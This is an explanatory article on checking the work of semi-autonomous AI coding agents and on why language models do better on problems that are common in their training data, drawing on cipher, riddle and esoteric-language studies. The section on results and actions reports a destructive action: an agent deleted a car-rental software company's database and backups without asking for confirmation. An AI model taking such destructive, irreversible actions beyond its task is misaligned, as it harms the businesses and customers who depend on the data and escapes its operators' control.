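# Checking the work of semi-autonomous AI agents on problems common in their training data

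## What does quality control of an AI agent involve, and when is a problem familiar to the model?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, editing code or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Quality control of agents means deciding which of their results to accept and which of their actions to allow. The usual methods are automated tests, review by a person or a second model, approval of actions in advance, and spot checks on a sample of the work. Most of the practice so far comes from software. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions on the public programming interface of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

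Careful checking sometimes takes more time than the agent saved, so users have to judge where errors are likely. One clue is how common similar problems were in the model's training data, because language models tend to do better on common problems than on rare ones.

### How an agent works

Suppose a company sells garden tools online. Its web service runs on Python, a widely used programming language, and on a popular framework, which supplies ready-made code for the routine parts of a website. The page that lists every order has become slow. A developer asks an agent to show the list in pages of 50 orders, newest first, with the total number of orders at the top (Task A). Programmers call this pagination, and search results are an example. The company adds a rule of its own that orders in a legal dispute must stay out of the list but still count in the total.

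The agent then works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "run this command and report the output". If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. For Task A, the agent might open the file that builds the list, edit it, run the tests, get one failure, edit the file again in response, rerun the tests and report that the job is done.

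The agent's final message is the least important part of quality control. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is usually the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and the closing message just marks the end of the run. A developer who reads only "I added pagination to the orders page" has not checked the agent's work.

The prompt also grows with every step, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An hour into a long run, the model may therefore receive only a condensed version of an instruction from the first minute.

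### What "semi-autonomous" means

Whoever builds or configures the agent decides how long the loop runs before a person steps in. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from how capable the agent is and how much it can access. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but very little power. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

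Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show the differences, they change only the role and keep the same agent and the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the user does | How the request plays out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | The user finds reports and picks datasets; the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request |
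| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over | The agent runs the project and asks which literature to explore further |
| Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent asks for a login or an access key, and for a yes to the report's format |
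| Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | The agent delivers the whole report unaided |

Such scales predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

A semi-autonomous agent works alone between set points at which a person checks or approves its work. The consultant and approver roles fit this description best, but the roles are hard to separate in practice. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey that asked developers who use coding agents about the five roles. Participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the final survey used a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The roles are still useful for working out what a person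 gets to see, and when.

Changing a product's settings can also move it along the scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, as described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A person who keeps that default is somewhere between approver and observer, because another model gives most of the approvals but the person can still interrupt.

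Anthropic's figures on agent use predate that change and come from late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all stretches of work in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By January, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure is an estimate because Claude classified each call from its surrounding context, which would not show any review that customers did later.

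### Results and actions

Quality control of an AI agent covers both the finished result, such as a code change, report or spreadsheet, and the actions the agent took to produce it. Wu and colleagues treat code and actions as separate things to check, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews.

In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting the company's database, and it deleted the backups too, without asking for confirmation. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported this from the account of the founder, Jer Crane. Rental businesses lost access to customer records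 and bookings, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, though the company later got the data back. Reviewing the agent's finished work, however carefully, would not have prevented the deletion.

A result can be checked whenever someone has time, but an action that can't be undone needs to be checked beforehand, or the agent needs limits on what it can access. In a sample of just under a million tool calls, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

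An agent can also take only harmless actions, such as reading files and running tests in an isolated copy of the project, and still hand over wrong code. This is probably more common than handing over correct code after taking harmful actions.

### Tests, pull requests and the two mistakes a check can make

An automated test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. A test for Task A could create 120 orders, mark 10 of them as disputed, and check that the pages hold 50, 50 and 10 orders while the total is 120. Tests are easy to rerun, and an agent can run them as it works and correct its code when one fails. If the agent also writes the tests, a misreading of the task can affect both the code and the tests. An agent that took the total to mean "orders in the list" would write code that shows 110 and a test that checks for 110, and the test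 would pass. Hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor edit, avoid this as long as their writer understood the task. They are one kind of independent check, meaning one that is unlikely to miss an error for the same reason that the agent made it.

When the code is ready, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. Reviewers can read the changed lines, comment and ask for corrections. Merging the request makes the change part of the shared code, and users of the service get it soon afterwards. If the change turns out to be faulty, the team can revert it by putting the earlier code back. Reverting is usually quick and safe, but it restores only code, so it can't bring back a deleted database or recall an email.

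Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends automated tests to verify that a coding agent's code works, and human review to make sure that the code fits the wider requirements of the system.

A check can accept bad work or reject good work. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, 20 of them faulty, and a check stops 15 of the faulty ones and 4 of the 80 good ones. Its catch rate, the share of faulty results it stops, is 75%. The other 5 faulty requests get through, so about 6% of the 81 accepted changes are wrong. In an easier batch of 100 with only 4 faulty requests, the same check would stop 3 and let 1 through, but it would also reject about 5 of the 96 good ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The results differ because the agent made fewer errors in the second batch. A team therefore can't use the catch rate alone to judge how much to trust the work that gets through.

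A stricter check usually lets through fewer bad items but rejects more good ones. Anthropic describes a set-up in which several prompts each judge the same piece of content, and the developer chooses how many votes it takes to reject it. Such a check is strictest when a single vote is enough.

### What makes a problem familiar

How often an agent is wrong depends partly on its model's training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet and including a lot of computer code. It gets better at pagination, for example, by predicting what comes next in the many files that contain it. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (a sum against the known answer,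 code against tests), and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Reinforcement learning can give a model a lot of practice on problems that are rare on the internet, but it suits problems that a program can check.

A familiar problem is one of a kind that appears often in the model's training data. Familiarity comes in degrees. It differs from memorization, in which a model reproduces a specific solution that it saw in training. It also differs from ease. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 2 and 13 are equally simple, but online forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while hardly anyone uses a shift of 2. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) notes that the shift of 13 is about 60 times more common in internet text.

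McCoy and colleagues distinguish between how common a task is, how common a particular input is, and how common the correct answer is. A task is common if a random sample of text is likely to illustrate it. Counting the letters in a list is a common task, but the number 30 appears in text much more often than 29. In one of their examples, GPT-4 counted a list of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a common task can have an uncommon detail.

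Task A combines a very common request, language and framework with an uncommon rule about disputed orders. In nearly all the pagination code a model could have seen, the total is the number of items the pages contain, but that total would be wrong here. A reviewer who considered all of Task A familiar would be right about most of the code but would misjudge the line that matters most to the company's lawyers.

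The format of an answer can also be unusual, even when its content is not. Anthropic advises agent developers to keep a model's output format close to text that occurs naturally on the internet. The same file edit is harder for a model to write in some formats than in others, even though a program could convert between them without loss.

Task B is to write the same rule in a configuration language that the garden-tool company's engineers invented to control its warehouse screens. The rule still shows 50 orders to a page, newest first, with disputed orders left out of the list but counted in the total. The language has a short internal manual, and no code in it has ever left the company. Pagination is as familiar as before, but almost nothing in the training data resembles the code the agent has to write. Task B may well look simpler to the engineers who use the language every day, since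 it takes only a dozen lines. The agent can read the manual during its loop, which puts the rules of the language into its prompt, but it still lacks the thousands of worked examples it has for Python.

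## Why do language models do better on problems common in their training data?

A language model's advantage on common problems begins with its training, which consists mostly of predicting the next word. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

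Penalties add up over the whole corpus, so frequent kinds of text shape the model more than rare ones. Suppose a million files contain pagination in Python and ten contain it in some obscure language. A slight improvement on each Python file lowers the total penalty 100,000 times as much as the same improvement on each file in the obscure language. The model can apply some of what it learns from Python to the obscure language, but whatever is peculiar to that language appears in only ten files and has to share the model's limited capacity with everything else in the corpus.

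*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a direct test. The experimenters took tasks unlikely to appear in ordinary training text, such as addition in which the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock. They mixed examples of each task into a pretraining corpus at chosen frequencies and trained models of several sizes on the mixtures. Larger models learned tasks that were too rare for smaller models to learn. Because the experimenters set the frequency themselves and kept the task the same, the experiment is better evidence that frequency affects learning than any comparison between naturally common and naturally rare tasks.

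### Why common answers have an advantage too

Next-word prediction also favours common answers, even in tasks with a single correct answer. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the answer's fit, or how probable this input would be if the answer were correct. The second is the answer's prior probability, or how common it is in text generally, whatever the input.

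When a task has only one correct answer, every wrong answer should have a fit of zero, so the prior makes no difference. But a trained model only estimates the fit, and it usually gives wrong answers a fit slightly above zero. The model can then choose a very common wrong answer over the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues made one of their test sentences, "Well, if they don't code, so be it", by changing "come" to "code" in an ordinary sentence. Suppose a model has to recover this sentence from a coded message. To use made-up numbers, the model estimates the fit with the message as 0.90 for "code" and 0.05 for "come", because the two words look alike in code, and "come" is 200 times as common in that position. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives scores of 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 for "code" and 0.05 × 200 = 10 for "come", so the wrong word gets about 92% of the probability. If more practice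 with the code had reduced the model's estimate for "come" to 0.001, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.20, and "code" would get about 82%. Practice on a task therefore makes a model less likely to replace the right answer with a more common one, and errors are most likely when the task is rare and the right answer is uncommon.

McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem of predicting the next word, without claiming that a model performs the calculation. They expect a system that solves the problem imperfectly to show the same biases.

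### The shift-cipher experiment

Shift ciphers suit this question because the same procedure decodes all of them. To decode "pbqr" with a shift of 13, you number the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from each letter's number, and add 26 if the result is below 1. P is 16, which becomes 3, or C. B is 2, which becomes −11, and adding 26 gives 15, or O. Q is 17, which becomes 4, or D, and R is 18, which becomes 5, or E. The decoded word is "code".

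With a shift of 2, the same word becomes "eqfg". E is letter 5, and subtracting 2 gives 3, which is C. Q is 17, which gives 15, or O. F gives D and G gives E. Only the number to subtract has changed, so anyone who can decode one message can decode the other. If either is easier, it is the shift of 2, since a person counting backwards through the alphabet has fewer letters to count. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, uses shift ciphers because a shift's difficulty depends on the number of steps, while how often it appears online depends on people's habits, so the more common shifts are not always the easier ones.

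McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 100 coded sentences for each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and included one example. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums used 13. They also created less likely answers by swapping unlikely words into news sentences and then shuffling the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The results below are for GPT-4.

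| Cipher and answer | Sentences decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Shift of 1, ordinary sentences | 82% |
| Shift of 2, ordinary sentences | 2% |
| Shift of 3, ordinary sentences | 76% |
| Shift of 13, ordinary sentences | 51% |
| Shift of 13, scrambled unlikely words | 13% |

On each of the other 21 shifts, GPT-4 got fewer than 3% right. GPT-3.5 got 21% right on a shift of 13 and none right on any other shift. Frequency did not fully predict accuracy, since GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

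The mistakes also fit the Bayesian account. On a shift of 13, GPT-4 mostly came close and erred towards likelier words, such as writing "others" for "otters" in a sentence about collaborating. On a shift of 10, it produced well-known sayings with almost no connection to the message, including the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy. A model with hardly any practice on a cipher can't estimate well how closely an answer fits the encoded message, so its answer depends mainly on the prior probability of the text.

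GPT-4 does worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order, but not because sorting backwards is hard in itself, as rare versions of a task often may be. With numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. With words, web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse.

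These results come from 2023 models that had to answer without first working through the steps. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would fail fairly often, and they claim only that rare versions are harder for a language model than common ones, not that they are impossible.

### Later tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering, closed much of the gap. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% at forming them from the second letters. The reasoning model scored 100% and 99.9%. In each of five pairs of common and rare tasks, it scored about the same on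 both.

o1-preview showed little difference between some common and rare tasks partly because the tests had become too easy. When every word in the list to be sorted began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it again did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. In the ciphers, it did no better with the common shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but it did do better when the answer was an unlikely one. It also used far more reasoning text on the rare cipher and the rare acronym, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. If newer models behave likewise, familiarity should matter most on problems near the limit of what a model can do, and an easy problem in a rare form should mostly take longer.

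The advantage of common answers shrank less. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model can produce a common but wrong word at any step, because its reasoning is itself generated text, and that it may favour a line of reasoning because the conclusion sounds plausible.

Explicit instructions help on problems that are rare in the training data. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes a strategy into the prompt, such as how to wrap from one end of the alphabet to the other when shifting letters. The gains were larger on uncommon shifts than on common ones, and the method also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting.

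### Facts that appear only once

A model could in principle learn a cipher's rule completely, but no rule determines a person's birthday or the name a company chose for a database column. For facts like these, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the errors of base models, which have gone through only pretraining. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

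The proof compares writing with the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and false. Any language model can be used as a sorter by accepting a statement if the probability that the model would write exactly that statement is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The sorter is then tested on a mixture of half valid statements from the training text and half false ones drawn at random.

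The sorter's mistakes translate into false statements written by the model. If it accepts 10% of all the false statements, each of those has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. The other possible mistake is to reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Here the proof needs the model to be calibrated, in the limited sense that low-probability statements make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. There are far fewer valid statements than false ones, so the rejected valid statements can fill only a small part of that share, and false statements fill the rest. Adding the two gives:

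error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − (miscalibration)

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the sorter's test. Producing only valid text is at least as hard as recognising valid text.

No classifier can recognise a person's correct birthday if it has never seen that birthday, because nothing about the name distinguishes the right date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if most of the birds someone sees on a walk are the only ones of their species seen so far, the next bird will probably be a new species too.

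Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will then concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model imitates text that gives a date, so it guesses one and is right about once in 365 times. The exact minimum error rate is about 18%, less any miscalibration, because the theorem allows about half a percentage point for the finite number of possible dates and about 1.5 points for chance variation in a sample of this size. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly 20%, which is close to this minimum.

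The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, that the questions resemble the training text in subject, that each fact can be written only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Dropping either of the last two assumptions would generally raise the error rate. The first assumption matters most for software, because much of programming follows patterns and a model can often work out something it has never seen. But a model without the manual can't work out the name of a setting in the garden-tool company's warehouse language, so it would have to make one up.

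Training after pretraining can bring a model below the limit, since a model that answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure makes no false statements. The limit doesn't apply to such a model because it is no longer calibrated in the sense of the proof. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages these answers. When a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, the expected score for guessing is never lower than for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which grades fixes to real software by running tests. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, for example, guessing is worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

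Looking things up also helps, as when an agent reads the warehouse manual, but it does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing.

### When a frequent association outweighs the prompt

A model can fail to use relevant information in its prompt. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

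*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) explains such errors as a competition between associations. A great deal of text associates "50 metres" with walking, but people rarely write down that a car wash needs the car. According to the paper's main theorem, the more frequent association wins, but the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version is more convincing. It allows the prompt to shift the balance by a limited factor, and the more frequent association still wins if its initial advantage is larger than that factor. For example, if the wrong association is 1,000 times as frequent as the right one, and the prompt favours the right one by a factor of 50, the odds are still 20 to 1 for the wrong answer.

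This account predicts that models will have trouble with altered versions of familiar problems. Changing one detail of a famous puzzle leaves nearly all of its wording in place, and the model strongly associates that wording with the famous answer. The altered detail is weak evidence by comparison. The account predicts no such error on a problem unlike anything in the training data, because the model has no strong association to mislead it. In Task A, only one sentence in the developer's request indicates that the total shouldn't be computed the usual way.

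*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) tested the prediction with 30 popular riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so no trick is necessary. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

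To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it links the error to the particular text a model has seen. However, none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and a riddle that ends with "How is this possible?" invites the reader to look for a trick.

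Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found a similar result with probability puzzles in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* Eight models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. When the researchers disguised a problem's familiar wording, performance fell by more than 20%, so the wording itself had partly been helping the models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models often gave the original answers to famous logic puzzles that had been edited until the solution became trivial. Its error rates mean little by themselves, though, because the people making the puzzles were told to keep editing until large models failed.

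Longer reasoning does not reliably stop a model from giving the familiar answer to a changed problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives the example of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle, changed so that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without a reasoning phase answered correctly that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

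In Hu and colleagues' own tests, more reasoning had a more mixed effect. Each question described a scientist in a paragraph that also fitted a similar scientist, then added a fact that ruled out one of the two. Across 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's about the same, at 2.5% and 3.2%. Models often erred despite knowing the relevant facts. At its low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could correctly give both relevant facts, when asked for them separately, for 61% of the questions it got wrong.

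Two of Hu and colleagues' findings count against a simple reading of the theory. When they put full profiles of both scientists into the prompt, errors fell to zero in six of the eight set-ups and to at most 3.4% in the others, so models usually followed clear evidence in the prompt. Models also made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers conclude that the link between a person and a particular fact, such as a prize or a university, matters rather than fame in general. They could not measure how frequent those links were in the training data, so the frequency is only inferred from the models' behaviour.

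*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of the competition. It varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with the same question about a coffee shop. It used seven openly available models, so the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" could be read directly. A model that had taken account of the car would favour driving at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking declined with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, and the car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A constant shift on a logarithmic scale multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as evidence does in Bayes' rule. For six of the models, the shift was too small to favour driving at short distances, and they changed to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3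 kilometres.

Newer models have mostly learned to account for hidden requirements of this kind, but some also apply them where they don't hold. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the requirement, for example by changing the errand at the car wash to buying a gift card. The five strongest of the ten models tested missed at most 4% of the requirements that applied, but all ten acted on a removed requirement in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right when the requirement applied and 18% wrong when it had been removed. A model that simply followed the most frequent association would not act on a removed requirement, and Li and colleagues suggest that some correct answers come from a habit of choosing the cautious option.

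## Do agents that can run and test their work still do worse on unfamiliar problems?

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a single chance to answer. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, which might make up for having seen few similar problems in training. Researchers can test this by setting the same problem in a common programming language and in one that hardly anybody uses.

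*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. The paper then set the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which hobbyists design as puzzles or jokes. It counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two esoteric languages. Each model received the language's documentation, and in some versions of the test it could also see what its program printed and try again, up to five times. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five languages.

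### Six agents in four unusual languages

Coding agents normally have much more to work with than five tries. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six agents, each a model running inside an ordinary coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. They dropped one of the five languages because its programs ran too slowly.

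In each language, an agent worked through the 80 problems in a fixed order, in a folder where it could edit files and run programs without limit. It started with a short summary of the language's rules, much like the internal manual in Task B, and had to make up its own test inputs. When it thought a program was right, it submitted the program to six hidden tests and was told how many tests it passed but not what the tests contained. After three failed submissions the agent had to move on, and a problem counted as solved only if a single submission passed all six tests.

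The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved and, for comparison, its published score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real fixes to popular Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Mean of the four languages | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
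| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The earlier study also tested GPT-5.4, whose best score in any language was 11.2%. The same model solved nearly every problem when it had a persistent folder, a command line and unlimited test runs. So for the strongest agent, being able to run and test its work almost removed the disadvantage of an unfamiliar language, at least on short problems.

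The weaker agents gained much less. Kimi K2.5 was within three points of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified but came last in the unusual languages, so a team that chose it for its SWE-bench score would have had no warning. Other tests of ordinary programming separated the agents more. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the same six agents scored between 41.2% and 84.7%. Some models have also memorized part of SWE-bench Verified, which may inflate their scores. Still, the unusual languages separated the agents more widely than any ordinary benchmark in the comparison, and the gaps were stable. When Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, the number of solved problems never varied by more than two.

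Rarity doesn't explain the differences in results among the four languages. Shakespeare is the rarest in public code and Brainfuck the most common, yet Sonnet 4.6 solved 70% of the problems in Shakespeare and 15% in Brainfuck, which is much harder to write.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

Brainfuck has eight single-character commands and no variables. A program moves a pointer along a row of cells and raises or lowers the number in the current cell by 1. A cell holds values from 0 to 255 and then wraps around to 0, so adding 100 to 200 gives 44. Input arrives one character at a time, so the number 12 arrives as 49 and 50, the codes for "1" and "2". Adding two numbers takes one line of Python, but a Brainfuck program has to turn the characters into digits, add them column by column, handle minus signs and turn the result back into characters, and the programmer has to keep track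 of which cell holds what.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem asked for the sum of two whole numbers, and the agent's 1,884-character handwritten program failed the hidden tests. Without being asked to in the prompt, the agent then wrote a Python program that printed a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

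Suppose the pointer is at cell 2 and the next step is to add 3 to cell 5. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand types `>>>+++` and has to remember that the pointer has moved. In the agent's Python library, a call such as `inc(5, 3)` prints those six characters and records the pointer's new position. The agent used small functions like this to build larger ones that copy a number or compare two numbers, and it reused them on later problems. When a test failed, it corrected the Python and generated the Brainfuck again.

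To see how much the generators helped, Sharma and colleagues took away the agents' command line and told them to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 29 instead of 79. Without a command line, the agents also lost other things, such as scripts that produce test inputs, so losing the generators may not account for the whole drop. The generators didn't have to be in Python. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77, and with Rust they solved 55 and 79.

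So the best agents did well in an unfamiliar language largely by doing the work in a familiar one, where their training still gave them an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues then tried two ways of passing the method on to three weaker agents. The first was a page or two of written advice drawn from Opus 4.6's successful session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler for Brainfuck, to store numbers as separate digits, and to test zero, negative and very large values. The second added a small library of working helper code, with no solutions to any of the 80 problems. The table shows the number of problems solved.

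| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Brainfuck, advice | Brainfuck, advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Befunge-98, advice | Befunge-98, advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone barely helped. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's unaided score in Brainfuck. The library's code came from sessions in which stronger agents had worked on these same 80 problems, so it probably suited the problems better than a general library would. Even so, the result is useful to a team with an in-house language. The garden-tool company would probably get more from giving its agent a few tested helper functions for the warehouse language than from adding another page to the manual.

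More chances to test helped only some agents. When Sharma and colleagues limited each problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30 trial runs, or set no limit, Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit rose, but Haiku 4.5 stayed close to its lowest score at every limit. Error messages help only if the agent can work out what to change. In the logs, weaker agents often edited the Brainfuck code directly many times, tested it once and then submitted it.

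When an agent writes Python to generate a Brainfuck program, a reviewer should ask for the Python along with the result. Nobody can usefully read 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and the Python that produced them is far easier to review.

### Newer models and other rare languages

These six agents are no longer the strongest available, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since come out. The nearest test of how the two newer models handle an unusual language is Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026). TIS-100 is a puzzle game in which the player programs twelve tiny processors in an invented language. Each processor has two registers and holds fifteen lines of code. Sixteen models received the game and its manual, and had 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved all 55 puzzles. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor of the model that came last in the esoteric languages, solved 52,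 but its score can't be compared directly with the earlier model's because the puzzles are different.

Players have published solutions to these puzzles for a decade, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But memory can't explain all of the models' results. The game scores a solution on its speed, its length and the number of processors it uses. The models found 133 solutions for which no entry on the players' leaderboard was at least as good on all three measures. Wincon withheld the leaderboard from the models and compared their solutions with a copy saved in advance.

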